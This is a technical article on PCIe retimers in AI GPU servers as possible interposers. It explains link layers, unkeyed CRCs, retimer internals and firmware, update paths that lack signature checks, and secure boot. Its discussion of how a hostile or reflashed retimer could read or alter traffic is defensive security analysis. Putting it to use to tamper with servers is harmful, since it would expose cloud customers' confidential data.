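# PCIe retimers as possible interposers, and how far IDE and TDISP protect against them

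## PCI Express links and what lies between their two ends

PCI Express (PCIe), a standard maintained by the industry consortium PCI-SIG, connects a computer's processor to fast devices such as graphics processors (GPUs), network cards and solid-state drives. Each connection has one end on the processor's side and one on the device's. In large servers, the signal often passes through other chips on the way, because at current speeds it fades over the length of a circuit board. A retimer is one of these chips. It recovers the data from the signal and sends out a clean copy, and it runs its own firmware. That makes it a possible interposer, a device between the two ends of a connection that can observe or alter what passes.

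### One write, three layers

When a GPU writes a result to the server's main memory, the data crosses a PCIe *link* from the GPU, which is the *endpoint*, to a *root port*. *The PCI Express Port Bus Driver Guide HOWTO* (Nguyen, 2004) defines a root port as the port where a link leaves the root complex, the hardware that connects the processor and its memory to PCIe. A link consists of one to sixteen *lanes*, and GPUs normally use all sixteen. Each lane has two pairs of wires, one pair for each direction.

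The PCIe hardware at each end works in three layers. At the top, the transaction layer turns the write into a *transaction layer packet* (TLP), the kind of packet that carries reads, writes and their answers. Xillybus (2012) gives a worked example for a write in the opposite direction, from processor to device, but the layout is the same. To store the value 0x12345678 at address 0xfdaff040, the packet needs four 32-bit words:

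| Word | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 0x40000001 | This is a memory write, and one word of data follows |
| 0x0000000f | The sender's identifier (zero here), and which bytes of the data count |
| 0xfdaff040 | The address |
| 0x12345678 | The data |

PCIe 6.0 rearranged the header but kept much the same kinds of information in it. Anyone who can read the bits learns everything in the header, including the address, as well as the data. The sender's identifier is just a number in a field.

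The data link layer, in the middle, gets each packet across one link intact and in order. Up to PCIe 5.0, the sender adds a sequence number to the front of the TLP and an error check, the link CRC (cyclic redundancy check), to the end, as GlobalSpec's *Introduction to PCI Express* describes. The sender also keeps a copy of the packet. The receiver recomputes the CRC and checks that the sequence number is the next one in order. If both are correct, it returns a short acknowledgement and the sender discards the copy. Otherwise it returns a negative acknowledgement, and the sender resends that packet and all those sent after it.

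This acknowledgement covers only one link. A read eventually returns data, but an ordinary memory write gets no reply. Xillybus notes that the sender gets no indication that the packet reached its final destination or that the write took effect.

The physical layer, at the bottom, turns the packet into voltages. It distributes the bytes across the lanes in turn and scrambles them. Because no separate clock wire provides the timing, the receiver has to extract it from the data, and scrambling keeps the signal changing often enough for that. The scrambling pattern comes from a published polynomial, so any receiver can undo it, including an eavesdropper's. The two physical layers also exchange short patterns called *ordered sets*, which never reach the layers above. Some train the link at startup, and others change its speed or compensate for small differences between the clocks on either side.

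At the root port the same steps run in reverse, and the root complex puts the value into memory.

Many servers have a *switch* between a root port and several devices, so that the devices can share the port. A switch has an upstream port that faces the processor and downstream ports that face the devices, and it forwards the GPU's write according to the address in the header. Pearson's *PCI Express System Architecture* (2003) notes that this routing only works after software has configured every device along the path. Each endpoint has its link to itself, so it only accepts or rejects the packets that arrive. With one switch in the path, the GPU's write crosses two links. The switch checks the packet when it arrives over the first link, then sends it over the second with a new sequence number and a new link CRC.

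### What the error checks protect against

The link CRC is the remainder of a polynomial division. Leaving aside some fixed bit inversions, the sender treats the packet's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial m(x), multiplies it by x³², divides by a fixed polynomial g(x) and appends the 32-bit remainder. If noise flips a few bits on the way, the remainder the receiver computes will almost certainly differ from the one it received.

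Up to PCIe 5.0, that check and retransmission were enough. PCIe 6.0, published in early 2022, doubled the speed of a lane to 64 billion bits a second by using four voltage levels instead of two, so that each level carries two bits. The levels are closer together, so noise more often makes the receiver mistake one for the next. PCIe 6.0 therefore adds forward error correction, which mrana (2025) explains in *Demystifying Forward Error Correction (FEC) in PCIe 6.0* on the blog of Cadence, a supplier of chip-design tools. The sender adds redundant bytes, from which the receiver can repair small errors without asking for the data again. PCIe uses three interleaved codes, each able to fix one wrong byte. Neighbouring bytes belong to different codes, so a burst of up to 16 bad bits on one lane damages at most one byte in each.

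Error correction needs blocks of a fixed size, so PCIe 6.0 packs its traffic into 256-byte units called flits. According to Das Sharma's *PCI Express 6.0*, each flit has 236 bytes for TLPs, 6 for the data link layer, 8 for a CRC and 6 for error correction. The flit's CRC replaces the separate CRC on each packet.

Das Sharma, an Intel engineer and PCI-SIG director, also calculates how often each mechanism is needed on a sixteen-lane link, assuming a raw error rate of one in a million. About 2 flits in 1,000 contain a single error, which the correction repairs. About 5 in a million contain more than it can repair, and there the CRC triggers a retransmission. Such a link carries 500 million flits a second, so roughly 2,500 need retransmission every second, which takes up 0.05% of the bandwidth. The 64-bit CRC fails to detect a damaged flit with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, or one in 2⁶⁴.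 According to Das Sharma's *PCIe 7.0 Specification* (2023), the next generation keeps the same scheme at twice the speed. The draft of the generation after that keeps both flits and forward error correction, according to Tom's Hardware's *PCI-SIG reveals PCIe 8.0 0.5v spec*.

These figures all describe noise and don't apply to deliberate changes. The polynomial g(x) is public and the calculation uses no key, so someone who replaces the packet m with m′ can compute the correct CRC for m′, and the receiver will always accept it. The error-correction bytes can be recomputed in the same way, and the sequence number is a plain counter. PCIe's optional end-to-end CRC, which stays on the packet as it passes through switches, also uses no key.

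### Redrivers, retimers and switches

Three kinds of chip commonly sit between a root port and an endpoint, and they differ most clearly in which PCIe layers they implement.

A redriver implements none. It is a mostly analog amplifier that boosts the parts of the signal the wiring has weakened most. Morrison, in *PCI Express Retimers vs. Redrivers*, notes that it amplifies interference along with the signal, and that it has no awareness of the data passing through. (Morrison is a co-founder of Astera Labs, which sells retimers, so the article's preference for retimers is no surprise. The technical distinction is standard.)

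A retimer implements the physical layer on each of its two sides. It recovers each incoming bit as a one or a zero and retransmits it on a clean clock. The specification, as Morrison quotes it, defines a retimer as "physical layer protocol-aware" and says that it splits the link into two separate electrical segments. At the data link layer, there is still only one link. Astera Labs' *FAQs* say that a retimer has no data link or transaction layer, which is why the specification calls its two sides "pseudo ports".

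A switch implements all three layers on every port.

| | Redriver | Retimer | Switch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | None | Physical | Physical, data link, transaction |
| What happens to the signal | Amplification, noise included | Recovery of the bits, then a fresh copy | The link ends, and the packet continues over another |
| Appears to software as a PCIe device | No | No | Yes |
| Added delay | About 100 picoseconds | Up to 64 nanoseconds | Much more than a retimer |

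The redriver and retimer delays come from Sledjeski of Texas Instruments and are for PCIe 4.0. The comparison between retimer and switch comes from Astera Labs.

The specification's *Retimers* chapter allows at most two retimers on a link. A GPU's write that crosses one switch travels over two links, so it could pass through four retimers.

A chip in a retimer's position could alter packets, even though the table shows that a retimer lacks the layers that deal with them. Renesas' *PCIe Gen3 Retimer Frequently Asked Questions* says that TLPs pass through the company's retimers "without effect", and *Retimers* requires the chip to forward what it receives unchanged, apart from listed exceptions such as certain fields in ordered sets. These statements describe how a correct retimer behaves and don't limit what a chip in that position could do. A retimer holds every bit in digital form. It can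 also undo the scrambling, because the specification requires it to record the lane numbers that determine where the scrambling pattern starts. A chip with added logic could therefore find packets, change them and recompute the CRC without knowing any secret. Whether altered firmware alone could make an ordinary retimer do this is harder to answer, and depends on how much of the data path the firmware controls.

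### What it means to trust a component

In security engineering, trusting a component means depending on it. A system's *trusted computing base* is the set of components that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. Designers try to keep this set small because the claim fails if any one component in it misbehaves.

A company that runs its own servers in its own building may reasonably put the whole machine in that set. This is harder to justify in cloud computing. According to Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, an attacker who opens running servers and probes their internal wiring with laboratory equipment stopped seeming far-fetched once customers came to rely on shared data centers that might be half a world away.

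A *confidential virtual machine* is meant for customers in this position. The host's software can read the contents of an ordinary virtual machine. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory and prevents the host's software from accessing its contents, so the customer has to trust the processor but not the cloud operator's software. By itself, this protection ends at the edge of the processor chip, and using a GPU means sending data beyond it.

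The customer also needs *attestation* to tell a genuine protected machine from an imitation. A component signs a statement about its identity and the firmware it runs, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for, and the customer compares the statement with the expected values. This shows which firmware the component loaded, but not that the firmware is free of flaws.

Servers also contain a second, much smaller computer, the *baseboard management controller* (BMC), which manages the machine independently of the main processor. An administrator can use it, for instance, to restart a server remotely after its operating system has crashed. The BMC commonly has its own wiring to the minor chips on the board, which can include retimers.

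In *authenticated encryption*, the two ends share a secret key. The sender encrypts the message and computes a tag from the message and the key, and the receiver rejects any message whose tag does not match. Like a CRC, the tag reveals changes to the message, but someone without the key can do little better than guess it. If the calculation includes a message counter, the receiver can also detect old messages that someone has recorded and sent again.

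PCIe has an optional feature, *Integrity and Data Encryption* (IDE), that encrypts packets and protects their integrity. *Why IDE Security Technology for PCIe and CXL* (Ying, 2021) lists "rogue" retimers among the attacking devices that motivate IDE. IDE operates between the transaction layer and the data link layer, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025). The data in a packet is therefore already encrypted when it reaches the physical layer, the only layer a retimer has. A companion standard, the *TEE Device Interface Security Protocol* (TDISP), governs how a confidential virtual machine accepts a device such as a GPU as trusted.

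Suppose the processor and the GPU both behave correctly and share keys that nobody else has. Judging by the layers alone, nothing between them seems to need to be trusted, at least as far as reading and altering the data is concerned. But the two ends have to agree on those keys somehow, and if they do it over the link itself, those messages also pass through the retimer.

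## How a retimer works and where retimers sit in AI servers

Retimers exist because fast signals weaken in copper wiring. This accounts for what the chip contains and how many links have one. Its contents determine what it could do with those messages, which matters more widely if more links have retimers.

### A loss budget at 32 GT/s

Engineers measure this weakening in decibels (dB). Every 20 dB divides the voltage by ten, so the losses of successive stretches of wiring add up. PCIe 5.0 sends 32 billion bits a second on each lane, written as 32 gigatransfers per second (GT/s). A lane that alternates between ones and zeros at that rate produces a 16 GHz wave, and at that frequency the standard allows up to 36 dB of loss between the two chips. A loss of 36 dB leaves about 1/63 of the voltage, so a swing of 800 millivolts (mV) at the transmitter shrinks to about 13 mV at the receiver.

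Chobanyan, Morrison and Alavi, in *End-to-End System-Level Simulations with Retimers for PCIe Gen5 & CXL*, divide the budget as follows. (They work for the server maker HPE, Astera Labs and the test-equipment maker Keysight.)

| Part of the path | Share of the budget |
| --- | --- |
| Processor package | 9.0 dB |
| Add-in card, including 4.0 dB for the device's own package | 9.5 dB |
| Main board, riser card and two connectors | 17.5 dB |
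| Total | 36.0 dB |

In one example, a server has 12 inches of wiring on the main board and 3 inches on a riser, a small board that holds the add-in card. A premium board material loses about 1 dB per inch at 16 GHz, so the wiring uses 15 of the 17.5 dB. The add-in card's connector uses another 1.5 dB. The remaining 1 dB isn't enough for the second connector and the vias, the plated holes that carry the signal between board layers, so the total loss exceeds 36 dB. At 80°C in humid air, the same material loses 1.11 dB per inch, and the wiring and one connector alone lose 18.15 dB.

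A link that exceeds the budget may still work. A more exact test measures the *eye*, the window of voltage and time in which the receiver can tell a one from a zero. The reference receiver needs an eye at least 15 mV high and 0.3 of a bit wide (about 9 picoseconds). In a statistical simulation, the example server's eye was 17.2 mV high in mild conditions and 14.7 mV, just below the minimum, in hot, humid ones. In a more detailed simulation, none of the ten standard transmitter settings passed.

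A retimer on the riser splits the link into two segments, each with its own 36 dB loss budget. The segments lose about 28 and 15 dB, so both pass comfortably. When Chobanyan and colleagues moved the retimer to the main board and switched to a cheaper board material, the link still passed. The decision to use a retimer therefore often depends on cost, since the designer can buy better boards instead.

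At 64 GT/s, PCIe 6.0's four voltage levels keep the highest frequency at 16 GHz, but their closer spacing cuts the budget to 32 dB. Suppliers advertise a reach beyond this budget. Marvell's *Alaska P Gen6 16L PCIe Retimer* gives more than 32 dB at this speed, and Broadcom's *5-nm 8-Lane PCIe Gen6 and CXL 3.1 Retimer* (2024) gives more than 36 dB.

PCIe 7.0 reaches 128 GT/s by keeping the four levels and doubling the frequency to 32 GHz. Loss in the copper grows roughly with the square root of the frequency, and loss in the insulation around it grows in proportion to the frequency. A material that loses 1 dB per inch at 16 GHz would therefore lose between 1.4 and 2 dB per inch at 32 GHz, and the example's 15 inches of wiring would lose 21 to 30 dB. Intel has a draft specification for retimers at this speed, the *PCI Express (PCIe) 7.x Retimer Supplemental Features and Standard BGA Footprint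 Specification*, which sets common features and a common pin layout.

### From a smeared signal to a clean copy

The GPU's write reaches the retimer weak and smeared. Wiring weakens high frequencies most, which spreads each symbol (one voltage step on the wire) into the symbols after it (Maurya, *PCIe Gen6 Retimer Equalization*). *Equalization* corrects this smearing. In the retimer's receiver, an amplifier boosts the high frequencies. A second circuit, the decision feedback equalizer, estimates how much of each recently read symbol remains on the wire and subtracts that from the incoming signal. Broadcom's retimer does this for the last 16 symbols.

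Clock and data recovery comes next. The retimer extracts the timing from the voltage changes and adjusts an internal clock until it ticks in the middle of each symbol. At each tick, the circuit determines the signal's voltage level and stores the result. The data is now digital, so noise on the first segment has no further effect unless it caused the circuit to misread a level. The retimer cannot detect such an error. It sends the wrong bit on with a clean waveform, and the error checks at the far end of the link have to catch it.

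The bits then pass through a small buffer, the *elastic store*. They enter at the sender's clock rate and leave at the rate of the retimer's own clock, which it derives from a 100 MHz reference. The two clocks never match exactly, so the buffer would eventually overflow or run empty. To prevent this, senders regularly insert a filler pattern, the SKP ordered set, which the retimer may lengthen or shorten.

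Finally the retimer transmits the data again, and distorts it slightly in advance to offset the losses ahead. In PCIe 6.0 the transmitter calculates each output value y from four neighbouring symbols x:

y[n] = c₋₂·x[n+2] + c₋₁·x[n+1] + c₀·x[n] + c₊₁·x[n−1]

The coefficients c₋₁ and c₊₁ are normally zero or negative, so a symbol that differs from its neighbours is sent more strongly than one in a long run of equal symbols. This compensates for the wiring, which weakens rapid changes most. Up to PCIe 5.0, the formula has three terms instead of four. The right coefficients depend on the wiring, so the chips have to work them out each time they bring up a fast link.

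### Forwarding mode and execution mode

A retimer spends nearly all its time in *forwarding mode*, sending whatever arrives at one pseudo port out through the other at the same data rate, including the idle periods when the wires carry no signal. It may change only ordered sets. It can change the length of SKP ordered sets and report measurements of its own signal quality in certain ones. It also removes speeds it doesn't support from the list that the two ends exchange during training, and marks its presence in the training messages. The retimer never appears as a device, but system software can read this mark from a register in the port, unless a hostile chip omits it.

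In *execution mode* the retimer stops forwarding and acts as a port itself. Maurya says retimers use this mode for an optional loopback test and for phases 2 and 3 of link equalization.

Link equalization has up to four phases. In phases 0 and 1 the ports start from preset coefficients and exchange the limits of their transmitters. On a link without a retimer, the endpoint then tunes the root port's transmitter in phase 2. It requests a preset or a set of coefficients, waits for the change to take effect, evaluates the incoming signal and tries again if necessary. At 64 GT/s it continues until fewer than one bit in a million is wrong. The root port can reject a request for values it doesn't support. In phase 3 the root port tunes the endpoint's transmitter in the same way.

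With a retimer, both segments of the link need tuning. In phase 2, the retimer tunes the root port's transmitter while the endpoint tunes the retimer's. In phase 3, the retimer tunes the endpoint's transmitter while the root port tunes the retimer's. According to Astera Labs, each phase must finish within 64 milliseconds at 64 GT/s and 32 milliseconds at lower speeds, with or without a retimer.

The two segments rarely finish at the same time. At 16 GT/s and above, the Retimer Equalization Extend bit in the training messages therefore holds the faster segment back until the slower one is ready. Maurya explains that without this bit, the endpoint could enter phase 3 early and run out of time while the retimer was still working on the other segment. After phase 3, the retimer returns to forwarding mode.

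During equalization, each end of the link negotiates with the retimer rather than the other end. The retimer generates its own training messages, and neither end can check where they came from. This behaviour is part of the specification, and it lets every retimer control whether the link works and how well. A link with the maximum of two retimers has three segments, which at 32 GT/s could together lose up to 108 dB.

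### Delay, and a short path through the chip

A read crosses a retimer twice, once as a request and once as a response, so the permitted 64 nanoseconds of delay can become 128, or 256 with two retimers. This hardly matters for a GPU that moves large blocks of data, but it matters much more for Compute Express Link (CXL), a protocol that runs over the same wiring and lets a processor use a device's memory almost like its own. Reading ordinary main memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, so the retimer delay is large by comparison.

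Suppliers therefore build in low-latency modes. Normally, data in Broadcom's retimer passes through logic that groups the lanes into links and handles the physical layer's protocol. In low-latency mode, data skips that logic and goes straight from the receiver circuits to the transmitter circuits. Signals on the link can switch this mode on and off, using a format specific to either Intel or Broadcom. Microchip's *XpressConnect PCIe Gen 6 and CXL Retimer Family* advertises a delay more than 80% below the specification's limit. If that limit is still 64 nanoseconds at PCIe 6.0, the delay is under 13 nanoseconds.

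Less of the chip's logic touches the data on the short path, so there are fewer places where something could alter a packet. This gives little protection, though, because the mode is a configurable setting and the longer path is still on the chip.

### What else is on the chip

Marvell's product brief describes a 16-lane retimer with 32 lanes of high-speed circuits, 16 facing each way. The chip also contains a microcontroller, temperature and voltage sensors, and the state machines that run link training. It can serve one 16-lane link or divide its lanes among up to eight two-lane links, so a single retimer may carry the traffic of several devices. It also has slow management connections to the rest of the server. Microchip says the BMC can configure its retimer over such a connection, and the firmware can be stored in a separate memory chip on the board.

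A retimer's firmware affects how well the link works. Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support notice for a server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, covers GPUs that disappear from the system. Dell often traces the accompanying errors to the retimers, and its remedy is new retimer firmware that improves signal integrity.

Retimers also contain test equipment, which helps the operator of thousands of servers find out why a link failed. Marvell's chip has a logic analyzer, which records digital signals inside the chip, and a "history FIFO", a buffer that records recent activity. Broadcom's also has a logic analyzer, plus a generator and checker for test bits. Microchip's can log the steps of link training, capture the eye diagram, generate patterns and inject errors while the link is running.

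These functions are relevant to how much of the data path firmware controls. To inject an error, a chip needs a circuit that changes outgoing traffic on command. A logic analyzer needs a tap on internal signals and storage for what it captures. Someone who took over the firmware might be able to misuse both. None of the three suppliers' briefs gives the size of the analyzer's storage or specifies whether it can hold packet contents.

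Rewriting packets, however, is much harder than corrupting them. A sixteen-lane link at 64 GT/s carries 128 billion bytes a second in each direction. A microcontroller running at 500 MHz would have to process a whole 256-byte flit in every clock cycle, which its software can't do. Only dedicated circuits can find a packet, change it and recompute its CRC at that speed, and an ordinary retimer doesn't need such circuits. Firmware can configure and enable existing circuits, but it can't add new ones.

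A hostile chip built for the purpose would have no such limit, and it would be physically easy to swap in if it matched the footprint of existing retimers. Marvell's and Microchip's sixteen-lane retimers both measure 8.9 by 22.8 millimetres and follow Intel's common footprint for PCIe 6.0, which is meant to let server makers choose among suppliers without redesigning the board.

### Ten retimers in one server

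NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* lists ten retimers in the DGX H100, a server with eight GPUs. Eight are in the tray that holds the GPUs, and two are in the tray that holds the main board. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1* (2024) identifies the retimers in both trays as Astera Labs' PT5161L. Since the GPU tray has eight GPUs and eight sixteen-lane retimers, each GPU probably has its own retimer.

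Other manufacturers build similar servers around HGX, the eight-GPU board that NVIDIA sells separately. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) notes that these servers normally have PCIe switches between the processor and the GPUs, so that path contains at least two kinds of intermediate chip.

The next generation, HGX B200, kept the retimers. ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware, photographed them near the board's edge connectors. Their number is less certain, because NVIDIA seems to have copied the sample listing in its DGX B200 firmware guide from the older DGX H100 guide. The listing again shows eight and two, but it also repeats the DGX H100's version numbers and includes four NVLink switch chips, where the B200 board has two.

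Retimers also sit outside the main boards. Microchip's diagrams show them on risers, on the backplanes that hold solid-state drives, and at the ends of cables between separate boxes. Astera Labs (2024) shows its own on the host's main board, on the accelerator board and inside cables. According to Marvell (2025), server makers have adopted its PCIe 6.0 retimers for GPU systems, and several partners offer copper and optical cables that contain them. A link can have at most two retimers, so an active cable with one in each plug would leave no room for others. Such a cable is also the easiest place to substitute a hostile retimer, because an attacker can swap the cable without opening the server.

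### High-speed links without a retimer

Not every fast link in an AI server has a retimer. Even Astera Labs notes on its diagram that not every system needs all the parts shown. NVIDIA has removed retimers from the main path in several of its newer designs, using three different approaches.

One is to shorten the path, as NVIDIA does in the GB200 by putting the processor and its GPUs on the same board. Patel and colleagues report that this reduces the loss enough that the standard design needs no retimer or switch between them. The connection uses NVIDIA's own NVLink-C2C instead of PCIe, so PCIe's security features don't apply to it. NVIDIA's *Compute Tray Firmware Update Process* lists no retimer among the GB200's components with updatable firmware. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin* that most of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs go into racks of this type rather than eight-GPU servers.

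In the same racks, about 5,000 copper cables connect the GPUs to each other through NVLink without transceivers or retimers. SemiAnalysis quotes NVIDIA's chief executive as saying that an optical version would have needed transceivers and retimers consuming 20 kilowatts per rack.

The HGX B300 replaces the retimers with eight ConnectX-8 network chips, each with a built-in PCIe switch, according to ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA HGX B300 NVL16 is Massively Different*. For the matching DGX B300, NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* lists eight ConnectX chips in the GPU tray and no retimers anywhere. This hardly simplifies security, because a switch handles whole packets as part of its normal work and is therefore better placed than a retimer to read or change them.

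Better boards are the third way. In Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB200 racks, PCIe 6.0 signals between the processor and the network chips cross about 500 millimetres (nearly 20 inches) of circuit board. At 1 dB per inch, plus the 13 dB that the PCIe 5.0 budget reserves for the two chip packages, the loss would be almost 33 dB before any connectors, exceeding the 32 dB budget. Chu and colleagues attribute the reach to high-quality transceiver circuits and better board materials. The materials initially included quartz cloth, which costs several times as much as the best glass fibre, and in February 2026 NVIDIA was exploring whether it could return to glass.

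A particular customer's servers may differ from the standard design, though. At an NVIDIA conference in 2025, Astera Labs demonstrated a GB200 variant in which a retimer board connects another company's network cards. Amazon's servers with its own Trainium 2 accelerators contain many Astera Labs retimers, according to Patel and colleagues. The GPU model alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether a given link has a retimer, and one has to check the machine's parts list.

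## How retimer firmware is stored, updated and checked

A parts list identifies the chip, but a retimer's behaviour also depends on its firmware, which an administrator can replace long after the server has left the factory. The easiest example to study is Astera Labs' PT5161L, the retimer in NVIDIA's DGX H100. The chip belongs to the Aries family, which in March 2024 was the most likely choice in any system with PCIe 5.0 retimers, according to ServeTheHome's *Astera Labs Fires Back at Broadcom with Aries 6 Retimer for PCIe Gen6*. Its datasheet isn't public, according to Chou's *Kernel driver pt5161l*, but Meta also uses the chip on a server board named Harma, and the software that updates it there is open source.

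### A separate memory chip

A retimer typically loads its firmware at power-on from a small memory chip beside it on the board. This is either flash memory or an EEPROM, an older type of rewritable memory that also keeps its contents without power. Microchip's PCIe 6.0 retimer can use either. The same memory can hold the retimer's settings, such as how it divides its lanes into links. Chen (2026), in *[PATCH v3] ARM*, describes two EEPROMs on Meta's Anacapa board that store retimer configurations. Both are 256-kilobyte parts on buses that the BMC controls.

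These buses use I2C, a slow two-wire connection, or the closely related SMBus. The BMC can also use them to communicate with the retimer itself. On the PT5161L, Chou's Linux driver reads the temperature, the firmware version and two status values this way. Microchip's and Marvell's retimers also accept settings over SMBus. The BMC can therefore influence such a retimer either by rewriting the memory chip, which affects every later start, or by changing settings directly.

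Someone with access to the board could also replace the memory chip or connect to the JTAG port, a debugging interface that Marvell's and Broadcom's retimers both have. What they could do through the port depends on whether the manufacturer has locked it, which the product briefs don't cover.

### One update, from web request to EEPROM

Harma's BMC runs OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware. OpenBMC's *eeprom device code updater* records a test of the retimer update from April 2025. The administrator uses Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. The first request lists the installed firmware, including the retimer's version, 1.31.23. The second uploads the new firmware package to the BMC, specifies the retimer as the target and sets the update to apply immediately.

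In the test, the BMC login sent with both requests is the only check on who may start the update. The retimer's entry in the list has its "Updateable" field set to false, but the update goes through anyway.

The BMC's web server passes the package to a separate program, the updater. *Code Update Design* (Gill, 2023) includes a "Verify Image" step at this point, but leaves the choice of checks and file format to each updater. The shared code for these updaters, which Hansen contributed in *fw update*, is written for PLDM packages. PLDM is a family of standards for managing components, and its package format puts a description of the intended hardware before the firmware image.

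According to OpenBMC's *EEPROM Device Update Daemon*, the code checks that description for the vendor number 40981 and the hardware name "com.meta.Hardware.Harma.pt5161l.Retimer". If both match, the updater marks the package as ready and extracts the image. This stops an administrator from installing another board's firmware by mistake, but not an attacker, who can copy both values from the public documentation into their own package.

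The remaining steps are in OpenBMC's *eeprom_device.cpp*. The updater sets two output pins on the BMC, and a switch on the board connects the EEPROM to the BMC. The updater then attaches Linux's standard EEPROM driver, which makes the chip appear as a file, copies the image into this file with the Linux copy command `dd`, and detaches the driver. In the test, the whole update took 46 seconds.

Neither this code nor Hansen's checks a signature. The updater also doesn't read the EEPROM back to compare it with the image, and it can report success when it has written nothing. If the EEPROM's file is missing, for example, the writing function returns −1 where the program expects true or false, and C++ treats any nonzero number as true.

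### Two sources for the version number

After the update, the firmware list shows version 2.8.19. This number may not come from the retimer, because Hansen's code labels the new entry with the version given in the package. The code's default function for resetting a device does nothing, and the test shows no restart between the write and the final request, so the chip was probably still running the old firmware.

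The updater reads the retimer's version when the server's main processor next enters the running state. It checks up to 15 times, two seconds apart, whether the chip is ready. Since September 2025, OpenBMC has first read the chip's firmware load status and accepted the version only if this status is normal.

The version number the chip reports is better evidence than the package's label, because it shows that the chip is running and has loaded some firmware. It can't establish which firmware, since the firmware may itself supply the number, and an altered image could also report 2.8.19.

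### What a check in the updater could prevent

OpenBMC verifies digital signatures on updates to the BMC's own firmware before it writes anything to flash, according to its *Code Update Diagrams*. The same check for retimers would stop someone with a stolen BMC login from uploading their own retimer firmware through Redfish.

A signature check on the BMC would do little against someone who controls the BMC's operating system, because they can set the two pins and copy the file without using the updater. A cloud operator has this control over its own servers, so only a check inside the retimer, and not the BMC login or a signature check on the BMC, would help a customer who doesn't want to trust the operator.

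The PT5161L may have such a check, but OpenBMC's code doesn't show whether it does. If the chip has one, the BMC would still write an unsigned image to the EEPROM, but the retimer would not run it and the link would probably stay down. Chou lists the load status without explaining what makes it abnormal, so a normal status doesn't prove that the chip has verified a signature.

### NVIDIA's and Lenovo's procedures

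The DGX H100 has the same retimer but different update software. NVIDIA's *Updating the PCIe Retimers on the Motherboard Tray* describes how an administrator updates the tray's two retimers one at a time. NVIDIA's command-line tool, `nvfwupd`, sends a package to the BMC over Redfish, and the document's example takes nine seconds. According to *About Firmware Updates*, the administrator downloads the package from NVIDIA's support portal and needs the BMC's address, a user name and a password. The new retimer firmware takes effect after a power cycle.

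Lenovo's *BMC shall provide Retimer card firmware update* covers firmware updates for retimers on riser cards. The administrator uploads an image file and two short text files. One text file specifies the BMC as the target, and the other specifies a retimer update and selects the cards by number (1 for riser 1, and 2 and 3 for the two slots of riser 2). Lenovo reminds the administrator to check that the number matches a card in the server.

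| | Meta's Harma | NVIDIA DGX H100 | Lenovo riser card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can start the update | Anyone with a suitable BMC login | Anyone with a suitable BMC login | Not stated |
| Source of the firmware | Not stated | NVIDIA's support portal | A file on the administrator's computer |
| Check that the firmware fits the hardware | Vendor number and hardware name | Not described | The administrator matches the card number |
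| Signature check before writing | None in the published code | Not described | Not described |
| Signature check in the retimer | Not public | Not described | Not described |

The blanks for NVIDIA and Lenovo are weaker evidence than the missing check in OpenBMC, because both companies wrote their instructions for administrators, who don't need to know what the BMC does with a package after the upload. NVIDIA's instructions mention external root of trust ("EROT") components, which are separate chips that have their own firmware and check the firmware of other chips. The instructions don't specify which components these chips protect, so the DGX H100 may check retimer firmware before the retimers load it.

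### Why operators can't freeze the firmware

An operator could avoid much of this risk by making the EEPROM read-only after installing a known version, but retimers need updates in normal use. For example, Dell uses a retimer update to fix GPUs that disappear from its eight-GPU server. The H100 and H200 need retimer version 2.10.42, which Dell delivers in a larger bundle of GPU firmware. The administrator installs it while the server is on, then cuts and restores the power. Dell's notice, last revised in May 2026, does not yet give a version number for the H800 or H20.

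Such updates reach large numbers of servers, and each one needs a working path from the administrator to the memory chip. A signature can protect that path only if the retimer checks the signature at every start, because someone could change the memory between updates. Because the updates are bundled, an administrator who wants a GPU fix may also install new retimer firmware without choosing to.

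### Secure boot, from the ROM upwards

A chip with *secure boot* runs only firmware that has a valid signature. Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot* sets out the Open Compute Project's requirements for secure boot, which apply to any server component with firmware. Large data-center companies share hardware designs through the project.

The process relies on two things that nobody can change after manufacture. One is a short program in the chip's read-only memory (ROM). The other is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the signer's public key, which the manufacturer burns into fuses on the chip. At each start, a retimer that follows Kelly's example would do the following:

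1. The ROM program copies the public key and the first part of the firmware from the external memory into the chip's internal memory.
2. It computes the hash of the key and compares the result with the fuses.
3. If they match, it uses the key to verify the firmware's signature.
4. If the signature is valid, it runs that part of the firmware, which can then verify the next part in the same way.

The copy in the first step prevents the firmware from being swapped after it is checked. If the chip checked the firmware in the external memory and then read it again to run it, someone who controlled that memory could supply the genuine firmware for the check and a different version for the second read. The public key can be stored in the external memory because an attacker's key would have a different hash.

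Kelly warns against checking firmware only during updates. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running firmware could bypass such a check and write altered firmware directly to the memory, where it would survive restarts. A check in ROM at the next start would catch it.

### The parts that a signature on the firmware misses

Chhodavdia, a technologist at Astera Labs, applies these ideas to retimers and switches in *Securing Connectivity Starts at Power-On*. The article gives general design advice and doesn't specify what any particular Astera chip enforces. It is useful mainly for explaining how secure boot can fail even when the firmware is signed.

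An attacker who can change the settings that control a retimer's firmware may not need to replace the firmware itself. The same EEPROM can hold both, and settings might enable test functions built into the chip. Texas Instruments, which makes retimers for several kinds of link, lets users add a CRC to an EEPROM image, but this catches only accidental damage, as it does on a PCIe link. A signature would also catch deliberate changes. However, server makers choose settings to suit their own boards, so either the retimer's manufacturer has to sign each set or the server maker needs a key that the chip accepts. Settings that the BMC sends over SMBus while the retimer is running need separate protection, because a check at power-on happens before they arrive.

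Old firmware is also a risk. If version 2.8.19 fixed a security flaw in version 1.31.23, for example, an attacker could reinstall the older version and exploit the flaw, because its signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the chip can keep a minimum version number in memory that only allows the number to increase. Kelly makes such a mechanism mandatory. Chhodavdia is more cautious, because a strict rule could stop operators from returning to the previous release if a new one turns out to be compromised.

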